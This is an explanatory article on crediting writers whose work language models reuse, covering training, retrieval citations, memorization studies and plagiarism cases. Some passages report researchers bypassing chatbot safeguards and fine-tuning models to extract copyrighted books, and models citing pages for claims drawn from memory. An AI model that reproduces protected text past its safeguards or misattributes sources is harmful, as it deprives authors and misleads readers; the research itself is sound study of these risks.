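# Credit for writers whose work generative AI reuses

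## What is credit, and how does AI text come to lack it?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. It learns to do this from human writing, such as books, news stories, encyclopedias, forum posts and scholarly papers. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and many also look up web pages while they answer. Their answers can therefore contain a writer's sentences, findings or style, often without the writer's name. Credit means naming the writer to readers so that she gains recognition for the work. Attribution is a broader term for any connection between a text and the works or people behind it. A link to a newspaper's website attributes a claim, but it credits the reporter only if readers see the reporter's name.

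### Four ways a paragraph can come back

Take an invented example. Marta Venn, a local historian, writes on her blog:

> The Orrin ferry stopped running in 1911, and nobody told the ferryman. He went on polishing the bell. His log, which I found in a biscuit tin, records forty more winters of weather and not one passenger.

Some time later a stranger asks a chatbot about the Orrin ferry. The answer might repeat Venn word for word: "nobody told the ferryman. He went on polishing the bell." It might paraphrase her closely, keeping her joke and the order in which she tells the story: "When the service ended in 1911 no one informed the ferryman, who kept shining the bell for decades." Or it might give only the fact that the ferryman kept his log for forty years after the last crossing. Someone who likes Venn's blog might also ask for a story in her style and get this: "The last train left Carrow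 in March, and the signalman was the last to hear of it. He oiled the levers all summer." That passage shares no sentences or facts with the original.

All four leave out her name, but she would not have the same complaint about each. Copyright protects the expression of ideas, so it covers the first case best and the bare fact hardly at all. Professional norms differ. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) point out that the Association for Computing Machinery, a scholarly society, counts both deliberate paraphrase without credit and using software to reword someone's text as plagiarism. They add that scholars care most about claims, while style may be what matters to a novelist. Venn, a historian, might mind losing credit for the logbook, where copyright helps her least, more than for the joke.

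Imitated style is the hardest of the four to trace to a source. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that ChatGPT can passably imitate the American novelist Ben Lerner, and they take this as a sure sign that the model trained on his books. It probably did, though a model also learns something about a writer's style from reviews and quoted extracts.

### How training loses the name

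Writing gets into an AI's answer by two routes. The first is training, the stage before release when a model learns. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes it plainly.

A developer first collects text. It might get Venn's blog from Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion web pages. Software then removes "next" buttons, "Read more" prompts and like counts. It can also remove the byline, so the name may be lost before the model is trained. The makers of the Pile, a large public collection of training text, removed copyright information from the abstracts of medical papers, and Meta stated in a court filing that it had stripped such information from its training data along with other repetitive text.

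Next the software turns the text into tokens, which are numbers standing for words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The model itself is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, the model processes a stretch of text and estimates, at each point, how probable every possible next token is. The Copyright Office illustrates this with a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England, I suppose". The software compares the model's estimate after "There are few" with the word Austen wrote, then changes the weights slightly to make "people" more probable there, which the Office compares to turning knobs and dials. A later example, from a Lemony Snicket novel, begins "There are few sights sadder than a ruined book", and training on it changes many of the same weights in a different direction.

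The link to the source disappears in this arithmetic. When training ends, each weight equals its random starting value plus the sum of all the small changes made to it:

final weight = starting value + change 1 + change 2 + … + change *n*

The developer keeps the total of the changes to the model's weights, and nobody can work back from a total to the items that went into it. The number 12, for example, could come from 7 and 5 or from 9 and 3. Even a full record of the changes would not settle the matter, because the size of each change depended on where all the earlier ones had left the weights. *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026), a March briefing from Creative Commons, the non-profit organisation behind the best-known free licences for sharing work, adds that the same information often appears in many places in the training data, so it is hard to tell which of them shaped an answer. Researchers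 are working on ways to estimate this, but in ordinary use a model "produces tokens, not citations", as *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) puts it.

A model sometimes learns a pattern so specific that it reproduces a whole passage nearly intact. The byline does not automatically come with it, because the model predicts a name the same way it predicts any other text. A chatbot can say who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* because a great many pages put the title and the author's name side by side. Venn has only one blog, so the training data probably contains far fewer pages that link Venn's name to the writing.

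Scholarly references give some idea of how well writers' names survive in AI text. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took 69 passages from medical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it without searching the web. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. The share was lower, at 35.3%, for the five models released in 2026. One of those, Claude Opus 4.8, declined about half the requests, saying that it could not give reliable details. Among the 7,581 responses that identified a real paper, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the list of authors was right in only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the first author was typically correct and the model had made up the rest.

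This test is strict because one wrong co-author makes the whole list count as wrong, and medical papers tend to have many authors. It also requires the model to supply a suitable reference, which is different from identifying where its own sentence came from. Still, a model that can recall a paper's journal and year but not who wrote it is poorly suited to giving credit.

### Why retrieval can keep it

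The second route is retrieval, in which the system fetches documents while it is answering. In the Copyright Office's example, a user asks Claude which show won the drama award at the 2024 Emmys. The model writes several search queries, and the system sends them to a search engine. The system then adds the full text of the top results, articles from CBS, Billboard and others, to the prompt. The model writes its answer using both the question and the articles.

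Here the system has the address of every page it used, so showing the reader the source is mostly a matter of keeping track of it. Creative Commons' *Attribution in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how Claude does this. The system cuts each fetched page into chunks and gives each chunk its own ID. As the model writes, it records the ID of a chunk that supports a claim, and the software turns the ID into a clickable footnote. If Venn's post were among the pages, her reader would get a link to it but might not see her name. Creative Commons recommends giving title, author, source and licence together, and finds that AI systems often show less.

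A page's address does not always identify a writer, either. Creative Commons notes in its March briefing that one page may hold an article by one person, comments by another and pictures from a third, and that the developer may know only the page's address.

Even when a footnote shows that a page agrees with the answer, it doesn't show that the answer came from the page. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) describes a way to tell the difference. In Venn's case, the test would change 1911 to 1938 everywhere in the fetched pages and ask the question again. A model that uses the pages will answer 1938, while one that still answers 1911 is drawing on what it learned in training, whatever it cites.

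Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that the test could classify came from memory. The four larger models still attached a citation to 89% to 100% of those claims, about the same rate as for claims that came from the page. The exact rates deserve some caution because the test partly measures resistance to absurd pages. For one model, the share from memory was 4.6% when the false date was a few years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. The models were also far smaller than those behind today's leading chatbots. On this evidence, most citations of fetched pages credit the page the claim came from. When they don't, the reader still reaches a page that supports the claim, but the credit goes to whoever the search engine happened to find.

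### Credit, consent, payment and permission

Writers tend to demand consent, credit and compensation together, as the "3 Cs". According to *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025), Monica Boța-Moisin coined the phrase in 2017 to protect the cultural property of Indigenous peoples, and creative workers later took it up against generative AI. Consent means that the writer agrees freely, knowing what the use will be. Compensation means that she gets something in return, usually money. A fourth element, copyright permission, comes from whoever holds the rights, often a publisher. Any of the four can occur without the other three.

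| Case | Credit | Writer's consent | Payment to writer | Copyright permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A publisher licenses its backlist to an AI company without asking or paying its authors, and the answers name nobody | No | No | No | Yes |
| A chatbot fetches a blogger's post, summarises it and links to it under her name | Yes | No | No | Disputed |
| A novelist is happy for a company to train on her book, but her publisher holds the rights and refuses; the company trains anyway | No | Yes | No | No |
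| A company downloads pirated books, and later pays the authors to settle their lawsuit | No | No | Yes | No |
| A chatbot repeats a sentence of Jane Austen's without naming her | No | Not possible | No | Not needed |

The first case is close to common practice. Wührl and colleagues report at least 26 licensing deals that publishers and platforms have made without the consent of the people who wrote the material. The fourth case resembles the settlement between Anthropic and book authors. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) treats consent and control as prerequisites for compensation. That holds for bargaining, since it is hard to negotiate a price for something the other side has already taken, but writers can still get money through a court case afterwards, as in the fourth case.

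Austen's case shows most clearly that credit is separate from copyright. Her novels are in the public domain, so there is nobody to ask or pay, but a reader who sees her sentence without her name still loses something. Creative Commons recommends crediting public-domain works even though no law requires it. For works still in copyright, its six licences let anyone reuse the work without a fee, within the licence's terms, if they name the source. In its *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem* (2026), Creative Commons stands by those licences but concedes that licensing alone cannot solve the problems AI raises for sharing.

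Writers do not value the four equally. Kyi and colleagues interviewed 20 creative professionals, six of them writers. Almost all wanted companies to ask them first, and all wanted payment if their work was used for training. They were split on credit. Some wanted recognition, while others thought they were too little known for it to matter or felt that it belonged to their employer. Some wanted their names kept off, including a designer who feared that a far-right group might generate images from a model trained on his work. The sample is too small for the proportions to mean much, but the designer's worry is serious because a name attached to text that the writer never saw can look like an endorsement.

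### What credit does, and for whom

Creative Commons' March briefing lists the functions of credit. Credit shows respect, as when an artist acknowledges an influence. It lets readers check a claim against the evidence. It leads people from a new work to older ones, and it can bring in money, because links send visitors to websites that rely on advertising and subscriptions. The briefing gives the example of a chatbot that summarises several news articles and names none of them. Readers cannot verify the summary, and the news organisations lose recognition that helps them pay for reporting.

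Each of these functions requires something different. A reader checking the date of the last Orrin ferry can use almost any reliable page that gives it. Respect requires Venn's own name, and income requires that people click or that someone pays her directly. A published list of everyone in the training data would serve none of these well. In *Creative Writers' Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models* (2024), an interview study of North American writers, one novelist called such a list futile because no user would look through 864,000 names. A fan-fiction writer in the same study wanted credit tied to each output, so that a passage owing a lot to someone's work would point to that work.

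Wührl and colleagues give the fullest account of what each group wants. They distinguish creators, publishers, platforms (such as Reddit or Medium), the AI industry, and readers or users. Creators and readers come first because they produce and consume the value, and the other three are intermediaries between them. Each group has financial and other motives, and the distinction matters for credit. A blanket licence can satisfy some financial motives without anyone working out whose text went into which answer. But social rewards require credit, because a writer can't build a reputation as an expert on ferries if her expertise circulates without her name. Users also have a stake, because someone who pastes a chatbot's paragraph into an essay may be plagiarising Venn with no way to find out.

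Because these interests conflict, Wührl and colleagues propose that the groups negotiate attribution for each kind of use rather than follow a single rule. The groups would settle first who is involved, then what attribution should achieve, and then which elements of a text call for it and by what test. The test might be that the output resembles an existing work, that the work influenced the output, or only that the developer used the work. When there are many candidates, they suggest that credit should go to rare elements rather than commonplaces, and to the oldest source first, so that people don't profit from copying a page to collect its credit. Under these principles, Venn would get the credit for the logbook even if a travel site had copied her story and ranked higher in the search results.

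The proposal's weak point is the negotiation. Wührl and colleagues admit that its outcome may reflect the parties' power more than their interests, and individual writers and readers have the least power. Some of the tests also require more than current technology can do. Finding Venn's exact words in training text is feasible where the developer has made that text public. But the story about the signalman copies only her way of telling, and most research on measuring text similarity has not dealt with anything so specific.

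## Can models repeat a writer's work word for word?

Exact repetition is the easiest to check of the four ways Marta Venn's paragraph might reappear, since anyone can compare the two texts. Language models sometimes repeat their training data word for word. Researchers call it memorization when a model stores particular text, and extraction when they get the model to output that text. A model can also memorize text that no practical number of attempts would extract.

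A memorized passage doesn't sit in the model as a file. The model produces text one token at a time, so the chance that it produces a given passage exactly is the chance of each correct token multiplied together:

chance of the passage = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

The probability that a model produces a given passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls quickly with length. If each correct token had a 50% chance, the model would produce a particular 50-token passage about once in a quadrillion tries. At 90% per token, it would do so about once in 200. A model is therefore unlikely to copy a long passage exactly unless it gives almost every correct token a probability near 100%, and ordinary prose isn't that predictable to a model that wasn't trained on it.

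### Why some texts stick

The two most important factors in whether a model can repeat a text word for word are how often the text appears in the training data and how large the model is. *ParaPO* (2025) summarizes earlier research, which found that larger models memorize more and that all models memorize repeated text more readily.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights had memorized most of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, while the version with 8 billion had memorized far less. Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole in-copyright books, could reproduce only four small stretches. These included lines from the King James Bible and from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which Coates quotes and which also appear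 on a great many web pages.

Model size and repetition in the training data don't fully explain what a model memorizes. Nobody fully understands why a model memorizes one passage and not the next, and for one novel that hardly any model had memorized, a small model did slightly better than the 70-billion-parameter model.

A model is unlikely to memorize Venn's paragraph, which she posted once on one blog. The odds would rise if forty travel sites copied it. If those sites left out her name, her words would appear in the training data forty-one times, with her name beside them only once. Copying can therefore make a text easier to memorize and also separate it from its author before any AI company collects it.

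### Why the usual threshold is 37 words

A model can produce the same words as a writer without having trained on that writer's text, just as two people can independently write the same five words. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in that data and 5,000 from entries dated after training had ended. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued with the passage's exact next words.

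When the continuation was ten tokens long, the model got 7.54% of the training passages right and about 1.84% of the new ones. Guessing could thus account for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization, so a ten-token match is weak evidence that the model memorized a text. At 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and about 0.04%, and the smaller one came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data. A match that long is hard to explain unless the model has memorized the text.

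In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) calls 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, the field's standard minimum. Venn's paragraph about the ferryman is exactly 37 words long, so only a copy of the whole paragraph would meet that minimum.

Even a long word-for-word match doesn't show that a model memorized a text if the prompt caused the match. Any good chatbot will repeat a sentence when asked to, whether or not the sentence was in its training data. Subtler prompts can have the same effect. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used a published method that searches for a prompt short enough to count as a fair test, and got an older Llama model to output a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The same method produced a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after that model was trained.

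The threshold is meant to prevent false claims about what a model has stored, but it is a poor guide to what deserves credit. "Nobody told the ferryman" is only four words long, yet a reader of Venn's blog might recognise it at once. Exact matching also misses copies with small changes. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) found that they could extract 1.42% of a set of Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B word for word, and 2.57% when they allowed a few tokens to differ.

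### Whole books from models anyone can download

The 2025 study that included Coates's book covered 200 books and 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers used to train models. The researchers picked half of the 200 at random. The rest included famous books, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta.

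The researchers moved through each book in small steps, giving the model 50 tokens at a time and calculating the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. To check the method, they ran it on four books published in 2025, after the Llama models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing came near the threshold.

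Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and J. K. Rowling's *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. For 43% of the Rowling book, it would give the exact continuation at least half the time. When the researchers then gave it the first few words of chapter one, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

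*Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers suing Meta, was at the other extreme, with less than 0.4% of it extractable from any model. Across random passages from Books3, the rate for Llama 3.1 70B was about 0.6%. That average is accurate but almost useless to an individual writer, because it combines a few books that the model has memorized almost entirely with thousands that it has barely memorized at all.

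Even when a model has memorized much of a book, it may be hard to make it reproduce the text. In *First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer Brown novel that Llama could not have seen. By that comparison, the model had memorized 68.5% of the older book, but only 12.3% of it would come out word for word within 100,000 tries. Some passages that pass the test for memorization have probabilities around one in 10²¹. A program making a thousand attempts a second would need longer than the age of the universe to produce one, so readers are very unlikely to see these passages reproduced without credit.

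### Copies from commercial chatbots

Companies add safeguards to their chatbots to stop them from reciting protected text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested these safeguards in four commercial systems in August and September 2025, using eleven in-copyright books and two in the public domain. They supplied only a short piece of each book's opening and asked for the rest.

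Their measure, near-verbatim recall, is the share of a book that a model reproduces almost word for word and in the right order. A program finds every run of words that the output shares with the book, joins runs separated by only a few differing words, and discards any joined block with fewer than 100 matching words. Recall is the number of matching words that remain, divided by the length of the book. This test is much stricter than a 37-word match and probably undercounts reproduced text.

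For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Ahmed and colleagues reported:

| System | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block, in words | Safeguards bypassed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | Yes |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 produced the text only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards, and GPT-4.1 still refused to continue past the first chapter. The other two models produced the text without a bypass.

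The table's figures can't be used to rank the four systems, because each comes from one run with settings chosen to suit that system. The books were also far from typical, since the researchers mostly picked titles that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized. Even so, recall was 10% or less in most experiments. The researchers did extract nearly all of *1984* and the two public-domain books from Claude. They extracted none of a novel published in July 2025, after all four systems were trained.

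Low percentages can still mean a lot of text. The 4.0% that GPT-4.1 reproduced is about 3,200 words, and the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 reproduced is about 3,700. A magazine would credit and pay a writer for either amount. But getting such output takes deliberate effort. The Claude run took 480 requests and cost about $120, far more than a copy of the book. By late November 2025 Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat app, so these figures describe a generation of chatbots that users have largely stopped using.

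### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

In March 2026, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues made a larger claim in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose in a given author's style, then gave the models summaries of books left out of the fine-tuning. In one experiment, they fine-tuned on Haruki Murakami's books alone and tested on books by 32 other authors. They reported that models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, with single copied passages of more than 460 words. They argue that the models had memorized the books in their original training and that fine-tuning undid the safeguards hiding this.

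The percentage depends on how the researchers counted matches. They cut each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and collected 100 outputs per summary. They removed any run of five or more words that also appeared in the prompt, then counted the remaining runs of five or more words that matched text anywhere in the book. The percentage is the share of the book's words that these matches covered in at least one output.

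Venn's 37 words show how this can go. Suppose that they are the whole book and that the prompt contains this summary:

> In 1911 the Orrin ferry stops running. The ferryman doesn't hear about it and keeps polishing the bell. The narrator finds his log in a biscuit tin, with entries on the weather for forty more winters and no passengers.

The model writes:

> The Orrin ferry stopped running in 1911, yet its keeper stayed at his post. He went on polishing the bell each morning. The logbook, which I found in a biscuit tin, lists forty more winters of weather and not a single traveller.

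Four runs match Venn's original: "The Orrin ferry stopped running in 1911" (seven words), "He went on polishing the bell" (six), "which I found in a biscuit tin" (seven) and "forty more winters of weather and not" (seven). None shares five words in a row with the summary, so none is removed. They cover 27 of the 37 words, a score of 73%. If a run needed at least 37 words to count, the score would be zero, because the longest is seven. The score would be 73% whether the model had memorized Venn's blog or rebuilt her sentences from the summary, which mentions the ferry, the bell, the tin and the winters in order. In the real experiment, the four runs could also come from four different outputs out of a hundred.

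Cooper made these two objections in September 2026, after people considering lawsuits had asked whether they could cite the paper. Cooper pointed out that 24 of the 243 results showed 20–51% coverage although no single output had copied more than 20 words in a row from its excerpt. Cooper also objected that the experiment lacked the right control, which would have been to run the same procedure on books published after the models were trained. Liu and colleagues had run a different control, in which they fine-tuned GPT-4o on machine-written stories. That model still scored 19.4% on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Cooper estimated that the outputs for GPT-4o alone cost more than $11,000, and added that a reader would need the original book to put the fragments in order.

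Cooper co-wrote the stricter book studies described above, so this is partly a disagreement over which measure to use. But the Wikipedia test supports the objection about length, since the model there got ten tokens right about a quarter as often in unseen passages as in passages from its training data.

A different version of the paper from the one Cooper quotes contains figures that are relevant to all three objections, though it doesn't mention Cooper's note. On length, Liu and colleagues report that the average score in the tests on other authors' books was 48.5%, and that 76.6% of the covered words lay only in runs of five to nine words. Runs of 50 or more words contained 5.6% of the covered words, or roughly 3% of an average book. These long runs covered much more of a few books. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of 50 words or more, and about 44% of *The Hunger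 Games*.

To find out what chance alone would produce, they scored books against outputs written for unrelated books and got an average of 11.1%, well below 48.5%. But a summary of one book can't leak the wording of another, so this control doesn't address the second objection. They also checked whether summaries that shared more with the original excerpt led to longer copies, and found almost no correlation. This is good evidence that leaked wording didn't cause the long runs, which Cooper had already accepted as genuine, but much weaker evidence about runs of five words, which make up most of the score.

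The paper shows that fine-tuning can bring out long copied passages, in some cases large parts of a novel. But the 85–90% figure should not be read as the share of a book that a model has memorized. Running the procedure on books published after the models were trained would show how much of that figure to discount.

### What people get when they aren't trying

All of these experiments were designed to recover text, but most people who use a chatbot want a letter, an explanation or a summary, and would be dismayed to learn that it contained someone else's paragraph.

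In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), Aerni, Rando and colleagues asked that year's chatbots for ordinary writing such as essays, tutorials, travel posts and stories, and compared the answers with ten terabytes of web text. Depending on the model, 7% to 15% of the chatbots' text consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared online. Rates were similar in tens of thousands of real conversations with older models.

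Fifty characters is about eight or nine words, so much of this overlap is stock phrasing. When the chatbots wrote news stories about events too recent for their training data, the overlap was still about half as high as for events the data covered. People given the same tasks still produced less overlap than the chatbots, and the typical human story or explanation had no 50-character match. The exceptions were some film reviewers, who had plainly plagiarised.

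Longer copies were much rarer. About 2.5% of answers contained a match of 100 characters, about half the usual threshold, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000 characters, or well over a hundred words. Any one user would rarely see a copy that long, but at that rate a service that gave 100 million answers a day would produce 10,000 of them daily. Asking the chatbots to be creative lowered the average overlap, but they still occasionally produced long copies.

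Explanatory text overlapped with text on the web three to ten times as much as creative writing did, and encyclopedia entries averaged over 27% overlap. This evidence suggests that models are more likely to copy from a historian like Venn than from a novelist, at least in short passages.

In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) applied the 50-token threshold to three models with public training data, so they could search the actual data instead of a sample of the web. When they prompted the models with everyday sentences, 0.4–0.9% of outputs contained a run of at least 50 tokens from the training data. The figure was 1.4–2.8% with sentences from sources similar to the training data, and 9.0–13.6% with the opening of an actual training document. Repeated use raises the odds of copying. When they ran each everyday sentence ten times,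 3.3–7.2% of the sentences led to at least one run of that length.

Most of the text the models copied was not the kind whose reuse deprives a writer of credit. When prompted with everyday sentences, the models produced long copies that included Bible passages and reading-comprehension exercises. When prompted with academic sentences, they often copied open-access licence notices. Most of the long copied passages occurred many times in the training data. But the models could also reproduce passages that occurred only once, so an author whose text appears on a single page could still be copied word for word.

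Neither study gives a rate for the chatbots people use now. Aerni and colleagues tested systems from 2024. Barmina and colleagues tested models without the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and they warn that this training could raise or lower the rate. They also left requests that mention a document's subject, title or author without quoting it, such as a reader's question about the Orrin ferry, for future work.

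## How much do models reuse without copying word for word?

Tests for long exact copies would miss most of the ways a model could reuse Marta Venn's blog post, and no single test covers the rest. Software can search for shared phrases, but recognising a reworded idea usually takes a reader who knows the field, and readers often disagree about whether a style has been reused.

### Counting shared phrases

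Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, tried to measure how much of a text someone could rebuild from phrases already on the web. They find every run of five or more words that also appears on a web page, then calculate the fraction of the text's words outside those runs. They repeat this with a minimum of six words, then seven, and so on, and add up the fractions to get the Creativity Index. A high index means that little of the text could be rebuilt from existing phrases.

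The invented rewrite of Venn's post that began "The Orrin ferry stopped running in 1911, yet its keeper stayed at his post" has 42 words. If Venn's original is the only web page that shares any of its phrases, shared runs of at least five words cover 27 of the 42, so 36% of the words are unique. The share is the same with a minimum of six words. With a minimum of seven, one of the four runs no longer counts, and half the words are unique. With a minimum of eight, no runs count, so all the words are unique. The four shares add up to a score of about 2.2, while a text with no shared run of five words would score 4.

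Lu and colleagues had five language models, including ChatGPT, write passages of novels, poems and speeches from a human writer's opening sentence. They compared these with published books, popular modern poems and famous speeches, searching 900 million web documents for matching phrases. If a human work was already online, they removed every page that copied, quoted or cited it so that it wouldn't match itself. The human writers' creativity index, which is higher when less of a text matches phrases on the web, was on average 66.2% higher than the models'. The gap was 31.1% for poems, 52.2% for novels and 115.3% for speeches. Telling ChatGPT to "be bold and creative" made no significant difference.

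When the researchers also counted close paraphrases as matches, the gap for novels grew to 102.5%. This suggests that some of the models' apparently new wording was a familiar phrase with a word or two changed. It also took fewer web documents to account for half the words in a machine-written passage, about 13 compared with about 41 for a human-written one.

Lu and colleagues caution that the phrases matched in those 13 documents may also occur on many other pages, so the documents can't serve as a list of people to credit. Some of the overlap also comes from the later stage of training, in which developers tune a model towards answers that people rate highly. This stage lowered the index by 30.1% when only exact matches counted, but by 8.9% when paraphrases counted too. The researchers suspect that models settle into wording that raters like. If so, some stock chatbot phrases come more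 from raters' preferences than from any one writer.

The size of the gap depends on which human writers are compared with the models. Lu and colleagues deliberately chose accomplished writers, and even among popular novels for teenagers, *The Hunger Games* scored 35.4% higher than *Twilight*. The models were also early. GPT-4 was too new for the web collection, so the researchers compared its writing with text from other models, and human writers scored 30.3% higher than GPT-4. That result shows that GPT-4 resembles other models, but we can learn little from it about which writers any of them draw on.

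### Rare phrases in bestselling novels

Many phrases that are common on the web belong to no particular writer. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, a study mainly about sales, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for phrases that might belong to someone. They counted an expression as rare if it had at least five words, appeared in no more than five Google Books volumes, and did not appear in a web collection of 4.7 trillion tokens. They then calculated the share of a book's words that were part of at least one rare expression.

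The books came from a sample of 14,419 self-published genre novels, such as romances and thrillers, sold on Amazon. The researchers ran the full text of each book through an AI detector and compared bestsellers in which it flagged more than 25% of the text ("substantial AI text") with bestsellers in which it flagged none. They also tested 200 novels that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes, and they excluded every tested book from the Google Books search.

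| Group | Books | Average share of words in rare expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 sellers, substantial AI text | 50 | 45.0% |
| Top 50 sellers, no AI text | 50 | 37.7% |
| Top 200 sellers, substantial AI text | 200 | 41.6% |
| Top 200 sellers, no AI text | 200 | 37.2% |
| Prize-winning and nominated fiction | 200 | 19.1% |

The two groups of 200 are the fair comparison for the prize-winning books. In that comparison, books with and without AI text differ by about 4 points, while self-published human bestsellers and prize-winning fiction differ by about 18. The kind of novel seems to matter far more than whether its author used AI. Readers of genre fiction come back for the same situations, and writers tend to describe those situations in the same phrases.

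Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that their measure shows only overall overlap, not whether a book copied any particular title. A novel with 45% coverage might share a single phrase with each of thousands of other books. One of their examples, "my stomach flip-flopping like a fish out of water", is a variation on a stock simile, and a novelist could easily write it without having seen it before. Such coincidences are probably common, since human-written bestsellers also have more than a third of their words covered, and it is hard to believe that their writers copied that much. If the Google Books index includes recent self-published novels, two books written with the same model could also match each other, and that match would not point to any human writer.

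The study therefore gives decent evidence that AI-heavy bestsellers reuse more distinctive wording than human-written ones. Among the AI-heavy books, those with more rare expressions also tended to earn more, with coverage rising by 7.6 points for every tenfold increase in revenue. There was no clear trend among the books without AI text, though the difference between the two trends fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. A writer could not use these results to find out whether her own book was among the sources.

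### A review in the *New York Times*

On 6 January 2026 the *New York Times* published a review by the author and journalist Alex Preston of Jean-Baptiste Andrea's novel *Watching Over Her*. In late March a reader told the paper that the review resembled one Christobel Kent had written of the same book for the *Guardian* in August 2025. According to TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use*, Preston admitted to the *Times* that he had used an AI tool to help draft the piece and had failed to catch the *Guardian* material.

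Graphic Online's *New York Times drops freelance journalist who used AI* quotes the closest passages from the two reviews. Kent's review in the *Guardian* called the novel "a song of love to a country of contradictions", and Preston's in the *Times* called it "a love song to a country of contradictions". Both then described the country as battered, divided, misguided and miraculous, in that order, though Kent also included "war-torn". Both went on to describe an Italy of performance, with circuses on wasteland. Kent wrote of "lazy Machiavellian Stefano", and Preston of "lazy, Machiavellian Stefano".

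The longest exact match in these passages is six words, so the 37-word test for memorization would miss the reuse, but a human reader spotted it easily. The passages repeat the verdict on the book from Kent's review and enough of the review's wording to make the source recognisable.

Preston says he wrote a draft himself and the tool "dropped in" the other reviewer's language. Neither he nor the *Times* has publicly explained how the tool got it. The Decoder's *The New York Times drops freelancer whose AI tool copied* reports that the tool took the passages from the web. If so, the system had the address of Kent's review and could have shown it to Preston.

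The *Times* stopped working with Preston and added an editors' note linking to the *Guardian* piece. As quoted in the press, the note names the *Guardian* but not Kent, though Preston apologised to Kent by name. Kavanagh (2026), in *A New York Times critic used AI to write his review*, objects that his apology implies everything would have been fine if he had removed the overlapping language. He could have done that by changing a few more words, but Kent's verdict would still have been in the review, and the reader might never have noticed.

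### Reworded plots and ideas

A story can reuse a novel's plot without sharing any of its phrases. *CopyBench* (2024) measures this reuse by counting how many events and characters from a novel's plot summary appear in a story written by a model. For Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, the list includes Scout and Jem befriending Dill, and Atticus agreeing to defend Tom Robinson. Meta's Llama 2 continued a story from its opening, and the count left out characters already in the prompt. Stories with higher counts resembled the novel's plot more closely. But study guides and reviews tell the same plot, so a high count doesn't show that the model learned it from Lee's text.

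Reused ideas are even harder to measure, because there is seldom a list to check them against. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) recruited 13 researchers who study how computers process language and asked them to check AI-written research documents for borrowed ideas. Earlier studies had asked experts how novel such documents seemed, but Gupta and Pruthi told theirs to presume plagiarism and look for the source.

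The experts scored 50 documents. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of them, all research proposals, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on topics the experts had named as their specialities. The other 14 were showcase examples from two earlier projects, including ten complete papers by The AI Scientist, a system designed to carry out research on its own. Scores ran from 1 (completely original) to 5. A score of 5 meant that each part of the proposed method matched a part of the method in one or two earlier papers, and a 4 meant that a significant portion combined methods from two or three. Gupta and Pruthi counted both as plagiarism. They then emailed the earlier papers' authors and adjusted the scores based on the replies.

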